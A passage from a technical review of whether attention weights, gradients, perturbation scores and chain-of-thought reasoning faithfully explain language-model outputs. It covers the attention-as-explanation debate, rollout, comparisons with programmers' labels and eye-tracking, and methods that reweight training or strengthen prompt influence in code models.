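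The highest weight mattered more than the random one. In roughly 8 to 12 percent of texts, removing the highest weight changed the class and removing the random one did not, while the reverse happened in under 3 percent. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the class. That alone is at most weak evidence against attention, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

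Serrano and Smith therefore removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking the vectors by gradient often needed fewer than ranking them by attention. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing makes attention a worse ranking.

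Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace's second test. They objected that a trained model computes its weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute it.

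In their own experiments, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all. Giving every word the same attention weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and so dropped the news task and a newsgroup task. They then trained eight copies of each remaining model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the copies' attention weights already differed a good deal, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

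Next they trained an entire rival model to match the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text, training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention,

where λ sets how strongly the rival must differ. Such rivals existed. On IMDb, one scored 0.906, level with the original, with clearly different weights. But for the same closeness in predictions, the rivals' weights couldn't move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

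Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the various weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. Its F1 scores show how useful the weights were as a guide to important words:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

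The original weights were the best guide on both tasks, and the rivals' weights were worse than equal weights on IMDb. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the rival's weights were as good as the original weights, perhaps because they had stayed closer to them. These results show that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but they are weaker evidence about which words mattered to the BiLSTM. A doctor's list of important words might help the simple network just as much without describing the BiLSTM.

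### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Much of the dispute depends on whether an explanation must be exclusive, meaning the only valid one. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "a waste of time", and either phrase is enough for a negative prediction, then putting the attention weight on "dreadful" or on "waste" would give the same result and identify a real reason. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, but think that a model should then highlight all the reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that exclusivity is a reasonable demand if an explanation is supposed to show how the whole model gets from input to output. They say that their rival models should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

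Redundant reasons don't explain the example with "was", though, because "was" is no reason to dislike a film. More likely, the BiLSTM had spread the negative signal across the vectors for many words, so the output hardly depended on which ones the attention layer weighted most. If so, the weights correctly record how the model averaged its vectors, but they don't rank the words in the review by importance.

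The argument about exclusivity also doesn't address the weak correlations with other measures, which Wiegreffe and Pinter found convincing. It doesn't address Serrano and Smith's results either, which showed that attention often missed a smaller set of vectors that was enough to change the decision.

Researchers still use the "an explanation, not the explanation" argument. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats it for a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The paper also tests whether the predictions change when the sentences with the highest attention weights are removed. This test supports the explanations better than the argument does, because it directly measures how much those sentences influence the predictions.

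### Repairs and alternatives

The simplest repair replaces each weight α with the length of the vector it contributes, ‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues found this measure matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights. It solves the problem of the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, but it ignores direction. Two long contributions can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and a later layer may not use a long contribution.

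Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), accounts for the mixing of information between layers. The usual method, as described in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), averages the attention heads in each layer to get a matrix Ā, averages Ā with the identity matrix I to represent the information that stays in place, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

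Â = ½Ā + ½I  and  R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and in every layer the second position puts 0.8 of its attention on the first and 0.2 on itself. Rollout averages these weights with the identity matrix, which changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. In a model that generates text, the first position can attend only to itself, so rollout attributes it entirely to the first token in every layer. After two layers, the second token's share of the second position is 0.6² = 0.36, and the first token has the other 0.64. After ten layers, the second token's share is only 0.006. In this example, rollout would attribute almost the whole output to the first token, whatever the value vectors contained.

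Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, and its equal mix is a convention rather than a measurement. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's vectors change. Rollout also gives the same scores for every possible next token, because all the candidates share the same attention weights, so it can't show why a code model wrote `return` rather than `print`.

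*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and compared it with a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the suppression method. These scores measure how well each method highlights the labelled answer, so they don't measure fidelity directly. A related technique, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a prompt multiplies it by sixteen.

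Gradients and perturbations depend on the output being explained, so they avoid one of rollout's main faults. As *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts, Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worried about the faithfulness of attention when such measures already existed. One practical reason is that attention weights are available as soon as the model has run, whereas perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP can require several hundred thousand runs.

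Gradients can also mislead. Suppose a score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 5 the gradient is zero, although removing x would lower the score from 1 to 0. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but people usually want to know the effect of removing a word.

### What perturbation tests assume

Researchers often use perturbation to judge other attributions too. They remove the words with the highest scores and expect the output to change. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind such tests, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of them holds for large language models:

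- **Model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- **Prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **Linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

The two methods of summing the numbers from 1 to n contradict the model assumption, and variation between runs of a single model casts further doubt on it. The prediction assumption is also doubtful because a trivial edit to the prompt can change the answer.

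The assumption that each word affects the output independently fails when a prompt contains the same information twice, as programming prompts often do. Suppose a programmer asks for a list "in ascending order" and also names the function `sort_ascending`. A test that removes one clue at a time would score both as unimportant, even if removing both would change the program. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since 20 words have more than a million subsets.

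Deleting words can also create text unlike anything in the training data. The model may refuse to answer or handle the damaged text badly, so a changed output doesn't necessarily mean the deleted words mattered. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a gentler method that blanks out words at random but keeps high-scoring words more often. This method is also flawed, apparently because it favors scores that keep more of the text. In one check, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17, and the random scores did better at preserving the output (0.132 against 0.052).

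They rescale each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model's input still differs from ordinary text because of the blanks.

### Tests on current transformers

Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using sentiment classification, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. Attention weights from the last layer were better than random scores at picking out words sufficient to preserve the output, averaging 0.49 against 0.43 on one model and 0.46 against 0.37 on the other. When the test removed the high-scoring words and measured the effect on the output, attention was no better than random on one model (0.77 against 0.78) and barely better on the other (0.51 against 0.50).

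Common gradient methods did about as well as attention at finding sufficient words, and were clearly better on the removal test for only one of the two models. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. So raw attention is weak evidence of what determines the output in these models, but replacing it with gradients doesn't reliably solve the problem.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain earlier text. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer, which raised the attention the tokens received by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't improve significantly at any distance, and in OPT-1.3B small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones.

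The lack of improvement is weak evidence, because there is little reason to expect that disturbing a trained model's weights would improve it. It matters more that such a large change had so little effect of any kind. But Dangal and Shakya tested small models and verified the increase only over a distance of five tokens. They also applied the same change to every head, so we can learn little from the experiment about what individual heads do.

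They also argue that fading attention doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. One of their comparisons suggests otherwise, because attention faded more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT picked the right name in 84 percent of trials, against 58.5 percent for LLaMA. Their better evidence is that both models became more accurate as the distance grew, even though average attention fell. This evidence is uncertain, though, because the spacing between the facts also changed.

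Two other studies compared attention with what models then did. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not, and attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. This study had only 36 matched cases and looked at a single layer. Both studies averaged attention over heads, so they could have missed a few decisive heads.

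Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic take a more detailed approach by building attribution graphs, which map how features (internal patterns that researchers can associate with an idea) contribute to one another and to the output. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses the same method and describes its main simplification, which is that the calculation treats the attention weights as fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, explains that the graph therefore shows what information moves through attention, but not why the model attends where it does.

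In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to fill this gap by tracing attention scores to pairs of features. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs. If the query is q₁ + q₂ and the key is k₁ + k₂, the score is q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂. A large term might show, for example, that a position about to name a variable attends to an earlier position because the variable was introduced there. This method explains what causes a weight, whereas the earlier debate was about a weight's effects, and an account of why a model wrote something needs both.

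### Faithful attribution as a prediction about interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful attribution by two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes, for example by removing a token:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the error that the user will accept. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states that the intervention produces. Both conditions apply only to a stated set of interventions, so an attribution can be faithful for removing single words but not for removing whole sentences.

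The definition helps explain why the debate about attention was so hard to settle. A weight of 0.9 doesn't predict any particular change in the output, so nobody can check its agreement without a rule that turns weights into predictions. Validity is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to inserting weights text by text into models that had never learned to work with them.

An attribution can also be faithful for single deletions but wrong for pairs. In the example with two clues to the sorting order, removing either clue alone changes the score for the original program by 0, so each clue gets an attribution of 0. Adding these attributions gives a predicted change of 0 for removing both clues, even if the score actually falls by 3.

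To achieve validity, Madsen and colleagues trained the model Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which a special mask had replaced some of the tokens. Text with masked words is therefore familiar input for this model, and the mask marks a word as missing. The model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Most code models learn only to predict the next token in undamaged text, so when someone deletes part of their prompt and the program changes, it is unclear how much of the change is due to the missing words and how much to the damage.

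## Comparisons of model attention with programmers' attention

Testing whether attention is faithful in code models is difficult, and many researchers have instead studied the easier question of whether a model attends to the same words or lines as a programmer does. Their results measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the words a programmer finds important depend on the task and the programmer, not on what happened inside the model.

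### Important words in a task description

Kou and colleagues made the most direct comparison for code generation. They used 1,138 Python tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 974 from MBPP, a benchmark of simple problems written by crowd workers. Two programmers marked the words in each description that they thought mattered for solving the task. They agreed to mark four kinds of words, which were data types such as "list", operations such as "sort", conditions such as "if", and properties such as "largest". A third programmer labelled the HumanEval tasks independently and mostly agreed with them (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The average description had 29.6 words, of which 7 were marked as important. In this study, "programmer attention" therefore refers to the words programmers deliberately judged important, rather than where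 they looked.

The comparison with programmers covered six models, from the small CodeParrot to GPT-4, and twelve ways of scoring the words. Six methods added up attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code. Four used gradients, and the other two, SHAP and BERT masking, used perturbation. SHAP deletes words, whereas BERT masking replaces a word with one that BERT predicts, then uses BLEU to measure how much the program's text changes.

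Kou and colleagues compared the 5, 10 or 20 tokens with the highest scores with the words labelled important. They calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of chosen tokens that are important with the share of important words that were chosen. They also computed Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

For CodeGen's top five tokens, the attention weights gave an F1 of 9.0 percent in the first layer and 28.6 percent in the last. A rough chance level helps to interpret these numbers. If someone picks K words at random from a description of N words, M of them important, the expected F1 is about

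F1 = 2KM / (N(K + M)).

With K = 5, M = 7 and N = 29.6, the F1 expected by chance is 20 percent. But these averages come from descriptions that vary a lot, and the chance level is higher for short ones. One of the attention methods had an α of 0.00, which means no agreement beyond chance, and an F1 of 24.4 percent, so the true chance level for five tokens is probably nearer 24 percent. CodeGen's first-layer attention therefore seems to fall on the important words less often than chance, and its last-layer attention slightly more often.

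Even this difference between layers may not be stable. In a 2023 version of the study, which used only HumanEval and a different measure, CodeGen's top five tokens covered less than 2 percent of the labelled words in either layer. Five words chosen at random from HumanEval's longer descriptions would have covered about 5 percent.

The averages over the five models other than GPT-4 show how much the choice of method matters. The gradient and attention scores in this table come from the stage when the model writes the code:

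| Method | F1, top 5 | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | α, top 5 | α, top 10 | α, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Input × gradient | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Attention, first layer | 26.9% | 43.4% | 50.5% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Attention, last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
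| Attention, all layers | 33.2% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Rough chance level | 20% | 28% | 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With twenty tokens, the F1 scores are nearly the same for every method, partly because many descriptions are short. "Write a python function to find nth bell number" has nine words, so a list of twenty tokens probably includes all of them, whatever the method.

Kou and colleagues recommend BERT masking because they found it the closest to programmers' attention. It is the closest by F1, and by α with five tokens. With ten or twenty tokens, however, the gradient method has a higher α, and with twenty tokens BERT masking has the lowest α in the table. So the ranking depends on both the measure of agreement and the number of tokens.

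More accurate models' attention did not align more closely with the programmers' attention. CodeParrot's aligned best, although the model solved only 3.6 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, compared with 23.7 percent for CodeGen. The 2023 version found no significant correlation between accuracy and alignment, but with five models, only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

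### Errors that the scores seem to explain

Kou and colleagues also examined whether attention could explain the models' mistakes. They sampled 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, and two of the researchers compared each error with the attention scores for the words in the description. They judged that the scores explained 57 errors (27 percent), of which 54 were CodeGen's (31 percent of its errors) and 3 were GPT-4's (8 percent).

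In one case, CodeGen was given a description of a function that counts the matching pairs in two lists. It wrote `return x == y`, which only checks whether the lists are equal. The word "count" was not among the highest-scoring words, so the explanation is that the model neglected it.

But these were BERT masking scores, not attention weights. A low score for "count" means that replacing the word hardly changed the program, which is reasonable evidence that the program didn't depend on it. This analysis provides no evidence about whether the attention weights would have revealed the same fault.

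The figure of 57 is also on the high side. In 25 of these cases, the relevant word had a high score and the model apparently misunderstood it. Asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen computed a factorial, although "bell" was among the highest-scoring words. The score shows that the word affected the program but not why the effect was wrong. Only the other 32 errors, 15 percent of the sample, involved a neglected word.

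Kou and colleagues looked only at incorrect programs, so we don't know how often correct programs show the same pattern. It could be common, because a list of five tokens can't include seven important words, and anyone looking for a neglected word will usually find one. The number of errors attributed to attention patterns also depends on the sample and on the researchers' categories. An earlier version of the analysis attributed 35 percent of 273 errors to two patterns, whereas the final version has five patterns.

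The low share for GPT-4 might mean that larger models interpret prompts differently, as Kou and colleagues suggest. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 rarely overlooks an instruction, so most of its errors have other causes. The researchers list several kinds of error that the scores couldn't explain in either model, such as wrong array indices, infinite loops and misuse of a library.

### What users thought of the highlighting

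In the user study, 22 computer science students with an average of 5.6 years of programming experience read eight HumanEval tasks with CodeGen's solutions. They saw versions of each task description with ten tokens highlighted, selected by SHAP, a gradient method or raw attention. (According to the paper's methods section, the raw attention came from the last layer, but according to its results section, it came from all layers.) The students didn't know which method had produced which highlights, and rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

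SHAP scored highest on all three questions. It averaged 5.13 for how well it matched the students' own attention, against 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for raw attention. When students rated whether they would want to see the highlighting in real work, the averages were 5.04, 4.56 and 3.48. SHAP also scored 1.26 points higher than raw attention for explaining why the model had succeeded or failed. But 14 of the 22 students did not trust the model after seeing the highlighting. Some wanted to see the reference code behind an answer, or which part of the description had led to which part of the program.

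These ratings don't fit well with the label-based comparison. Over all the tasks, SHAP had a lower F1 than the attention from all layers, whether the list had 5, 10 or 20 tokens, but the students found SHAP much closer to their own attention. The small sample may explain this, since the students saw only eight tasks and one model. People may also judge a set of highlighted words as a whole, so that a few silly choices matter more than the number of matches.

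The students also could not tell whether the highlighting explained CodeGen's success or failure, because they saw the description, the program and the highlighted words but not what CodeGen would have generated from a different description. Their ratings for this statement therefore measure how convincing they found the explanation.

### Where programmers look when they read code

Other researchers have recorded what programmers look at, usually while they read existing code. *Thinking Like a Developer?* (Paltenghi and Pradel, 2021) collected 1,508 records from 91 people. The participants saw blurred Java code and had to move the mouse over it to make parts of it readable, which let the researchers record attention without an eye tracker. Their task was to choose a name for a method (a Java function) based on its body. The researchers gave the same task to two neural networks, a small transformer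 and a convolutional network.

Both networks had two kinds of attention. Regular attention collects information for later steps, while copy attention selects input words for the network to reuse in its output. Copy attention matched the participants' attention much more closely. Slides from a talk by Pradel (2023) give the rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Copy attention scored 0.49 in the convolutional network and 0.47 in the transformer, while regular attention scored 0.08 and −0.20.

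Copy attention is connected to the output much more directly than regular attention is. If a method's body contains the word "status" and the name should be `updateStatus`, a person will probably notice "status" and a network can copy it. This makes the good match between copy attention and programmers' attention easy to understand, but the match doesn't extend to present-day code models, which mostly have only regular attention. In the transformer, much of that attention went to syntax that people ignored, and little went to the strings they found important.

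Agreement was higher when the networks' predictions were reasonably accurate. For the transformer's regular attention, the correlation rose from −0.20 to 0.02, and for its copy attention from 0.47 to 0.55. Pradel concludes that more human-like predictions are more accurate. However, easy methods could produce the same pattern. If the right name is easy to spot in the code, people look at it and networks copy it, so agreement and accuracy can both be high without one causing the other.

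*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) used the same blurring technique to compare developers with two program repair models. In the study, 27 developers made 98 attempts to fix bugs in short Java programs. A later review of this work describes overlaps in what people and models attended to. The models still performed poorly. According to Pradel, only 2 of the 80 top-ranked patches from each model were plausible fixes, while developers succeeded in 68 of their 98 attempts.

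*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) used an eye tracker and an ordinary code editor, because moving a mouse over blurred text is an unnatural way to read. In 92 sessions, 25 developers answered questions about Python, C++ and C# programs, such as whether two threads could end up waiting for each other forever. Three language models answered the same questions. The correlation between developers' gaze and the models' attention was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, both trained on a lot of code, but only 0.04 for GPT-J, trained mainly on ordinary text.

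The researchers then tried to predict where a developer would look next. Their new method, follow-up attention, gives a pair of tokens a high score if the same later tokens attend to one of them in one layer and to the other in the next layer. The method treats successive layers like successive glances. For each starting point, the researchers listed the three most likely next lines according to the model and according to a developer's recorded gaze. The lists overlapped by 47 percent on average, compared with 42.3 percent when the predictions came from another developer's session instead of the model.

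This doesn't mean that CodeGen reads code more like a developer than other developers do. A single session is a noisy record, since people glance at lines by accident and read in different orders, while the model's scores combine many layers and heads. An editor could still use the scores to suggest which line to read next. The scores wouldn't need to be faithful to how CodeGen writes code, because users would care only whether the suggestions helped.

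Follow-up attention matched developers best when it was computed from the early layers, and Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the initial representation of each token might be almost enough for this match. Developers often follow a variable through the code, and an early layer can connect two uses of the same name without computing what the program does. If that is what happens, we can learn little from CodeGen's best match with developers about the later processing that leads to its answers.

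### A null result with SHAP

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) compared eye-tracking data from 27 programmers with models' SHAP scores rather than their attention weights. Using SHAP also allowed the researchers to study GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal values are not public. People and models wrote short summaries of the same 68 Java methods. The researchers measured how often and how long programmers' eyes rested on each element of the code, then correlated these measurements with the SHAP scores.

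For every model, at least 78 percent of the methods showed no significant correlation between the model's attention and the programmers'. The significant correlations were often around 0.5 or −0.5, so a model's attention could be similar to a programmer's on one method and tend in the opposite direction on the next. Compared with the programmers, the models relied more on comments, return values and literals (fixed values written into the code), and less on calls to other methods.

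The models' SHAP scores did agree with one another, with average correlations between 0.55 and 0.76 on methods where the correlation was significant. This makes it less likely that the scores were just noise. The models may have used similar parts of the code, or SHAP may have the same biases whatever the model.

Agreement with programmers was not significantly related to summary quality either. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 two human-written summaries as examples. Its summaries became more like the human ones, but its SHAP scores came no closer to human gaze. A model can thus write about code more like people do without its output depending more on the parts of the code they look at.

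### Why the results differ

These studies all compare "attention" in people and models, but hardly any two of them measure the same things:

| Study | Programmers' task | Record of their attention | Scores for the model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | Mark important words in a description | Labels | Attention, gradients, perturbation | Average F1 of 24 to 46% for five tokens, depending on the method |
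| Paltenghi and Pradel | Name a method | Mouse movements over blurred code | Attention | 0.47 to 0.49 for copy attention, −0.20 to 0.08 for regular attention |
| Paltenghi and colleagues | Answer questions about code | Eye tracking | Attention | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues | Summarize a method | Eye tracking | SHAP | No significant correlation for most methods |

Gaze and labels differ because people look longest at what they find difficult, which may not be what matters most. A programmer might label "not" as important but read it in a fraction of a second, then spend ten seconds on a nested loop. The blurred interface also distorts the results, because revealing code takes effort and people may not bother to reveal code they can guess.

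The scores for models differ just as much. SHAP tries to measure a word's influence on the output directly, whereas an attention weight can misstate it. For example, deleting an unusual method name could change a summary even if no head gave the name much weight. The scores also depend on the layer. The last layer usually agreed best with the labels among the attention methods of Kou and colleagues, whereas early layers were better at predicting gaze. These findings are compatible, because picking out the requirements in an English description is a different task from finding the next relevant line in a program.

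The tasks may also call for different strategies. A programmer naming a method can often stop at a revealing word, but one ruling out a deadlock must trace the whole program. Because the studies differ in so many ways, they can't show which difference accounts for the mixed results. A better comparison would keep the people, the code and the model the same and change only the way of scoring the input.

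### Why agreement can't establish fidelity

Kou and colleagues conclude from the poor overlap with their labels that language models don't reason about programming tasks as people do. That follows only if the scores correctly represent what the models relied on. If CodeGen's first-layer weights misrepresent this, the mismatch may come from the weights, and CodeGen might depend on exactly the words a programmer would choose. The twelve methods rank the words of the same description differently for the same model, so they can't all correctly identify which words influenced the code most.

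A close match would be no better as evidence. A tool that highlighted every data type, operation, condition and property in the description, without using the model, would agree almost perfectly with the two programmers. But it would highlight the same words for CodeGen, for GPT-4 and for a model that had memorised the solution and retrieved it from the function's name. A faithful attribution for that last model would highlight the name, not the description, so its agreement with the programmers would be close to zero.

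Faulty programs make the problem worse. If a model writes the wrong code because it neglected the word "count", a faithful attribution must give "count" a low score, so it must disagree with a programmer who knows that the word matters. An attribution that agreed with the programmer would hide the cause of the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg don't want human-provided answers in tests of faithfulness for the same reason.

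Agreement between model and programmer attention might still be useful if it predicts which outputs are correct, but the evidence for this is mixed. Paltenghi and Pradel found such a relation for method names. Paltenghi and colleagues found one for InCoder but not for CodeGen or GPT-J, and Li and colleagues found none for summaries. Even if the relation were reliable, agreement would help identify bad outputs without explaining how the model produced them.

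A mismatch between a model's attention and programmers' attention can still suggest what to test. If the model's highest scores are on a bracket and the word "the", a researcher can change those tokens, then change the words a programmer would focus on, and run the resulting programs. The evidence about the model would come from this test rather than from the comparison with programmers.

### Training models on programmers' gaze

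Some researchers have tried to make models attend more like programmers and measured whether the models then perform better. *EyeLayer* and similar projects build eye-tracking patterns into models that summarize code. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) describes a method that rewards a code model during training for outputs that fit programmers' gaze.

The most detailed results come from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EyeMulator*. They used recordings of 27 programmers to estimate how likely people are to look at each kind of code element. Loops, for instance, had 7,876 hits and 4,876 misses, which gives an estimate of 7,876 / 12,752 = 0.62. During training, the model then received a larger penalty for mistakes on elements that people tend to look at:

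loss = −Σ wⱼ log P(xⱼ)

P(xⱼ) is the probability the model gives to the correct token xⱼ, and the weight wⱼ is larger for kinds of tokens that people look at more often and for rare ones. A second term favours tokens on a simulated path of human gaze.

They tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on completing Java code, translating it into C# and summarizing it, each with a small and a large training set. The method improved the scores in all 36 comparisons. With the large training set, for example, Llama-3.2-1B completed 85.1 percent of the Java examples exactly, compared with 81.9 percent after ordinary training. They reported selected runs that passed their quality checks, so the gains may look larger and more consistent than they would be across typical runs.

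The gains are also poor evidence that human-like attention helps. The w in the formula weights training mistakes, not attention, and the model's attention hardly changed. In code completion, one measure of the focus of Llama's attention fell from 0.80347 to 0.80345. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the gaze-based weights with random ones, Llama still completed 84.4 percent of the examples, keeping about three-quarters of the gain.

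In translation, random weights did much worse than gaze-based ones. DeepSeek-Coder scored 52.4 percent with random weights and 65.7 percent with the full method. But removing only the estimates for each kind of element lowered its score almost as much, to 53.1 percent, and so did removing only the part based on rarity and gaze paths, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from information about where programmers look.

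### Strengthening the influence of the prompt

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, suspect instead that models attend less to the prompt as they generate code. In five code models, the share of last-layer attention on the prompt fell as the program grew. Incorrect programs were also about 60 percent longer on average than correct ones, and the difference remained among tasks of similar difficulty. Tian and Zhang infer that reduced attention to the prompt causes errors.

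Neither observation establishes this. Attention weights add up to 1, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the model writes more code. If a model attended equally to every position, a prompt of 100 tokens would receive half the attention after 100 tokens of code and a quarter after 300. And a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem may write a longer program regardless of how much it attends to the prompt.

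Their remedy doesn't change the attention weights. At each step, the model calculates a score for every possible next token, once with the full prompt and once with a selected part of the prompt masked. The method then exaggerates the difference:

new score = masked score + ω × (full score − masked score)

With ω = 1, this leaves the original score unchanged. Suppose the full prompt gives `sorted` a score of 2.0 and `list` a score of 2.1, so the model would normally write `list`. With the description masked, the scores are 1.0 and 2.4, so the description raises the score of `sorted` by 1.0 and lowers that of `list` by 0.3. Setting ω = 1.25 multiplies these changes by 1.25. The scores become 1.0 + 1.25 × 1.0 = 2.25 for `sorted` and 2.4 − 1.25 × 0.3 = 2.03 for `list`, so the model writes `sorted` instead.

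The code often improved. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went from solving 75.6 percent of HumanEval with one program per task to 88.5 percent, the largest gain among the six models tested. However, these experiments used the method only after the model's first program had failed a test. This gave the model a second attempt, which could turn failures into successes but not the reverse. Without test cases to trigger the method, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 percentage points, so the second attempt can't explain all of the improvement.

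The gains were also largest for long prompts. With the method switched on for every task, they averaged 11.7 points in the third of HumanEval with the longest prompts and 1.1 points in the third with the shortest. This fits the idea that models neglect parts of a long description. However, the models also had more room to improve on the long prompts, since they had solved only 30.8 percent of those tasks without the method, compared with 74.3 percent of the tasks with the shortest prompts.

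So the prompt had too little influence on some programs, and increasing that influence helped. Low attention weights were not necessarily the reason, because masking the prompt removes its influence by every route through the network. Tian and Zhang also tested PASTA, which directly edits attention in heads selected for their effect on performance. It raised the success rate by 1.2 points, compared with 7.7 for their own method. They consider direct edits brittle because the rest of the network has not adapted to them, so the gain may be small more because attention is hard to edit than because it is unimportant.

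In one experiment, Tian and Zhang strengthened only the words in the English description that programmers had labelled as important in the dataset from Kou and colleagues. The gain on HumanEval was 3.66 points, compared with 5.48 when they strengthened the whole description. They suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, and that separators and other tokens with little meaning may still help it write valid code. If they are right, the labelled words would make a convincing explanation of the program but omit part of what the model used to write it.

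## Tests of whether written reasoning reveals what caused an answer

A chain of thought gives reasons in sentences, whereas readers have to guess why a highlighted word mattered. Researchers can test those reasons by adding a known cause to the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it, or by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Nearly all of these tests have used multiple-choice, factual or mathematical questions instead of programming tasks, probably because letters and numbers are easier to compare between runs than programs.

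### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide a model's run into a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. If the chain is faithful, the information that decides the answer goes from the prompt into the chain and from the chain into the answer. If it isn't, some of that information goes straight from the prompt to the answer. They derive three requirements:

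- **Sufficiency.** The chain determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness.** For someone who has read the chain, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity.** Changing C changes A.

H(A | C) is an entropy, which measures how uncertain a reader of the chain still is about the answer. It is 0 bits if the chain settles the answer and 1 bit if two answers remain equally likely. I(P; A | C) is the amount of this uncertainty that the prompt would remove:

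I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

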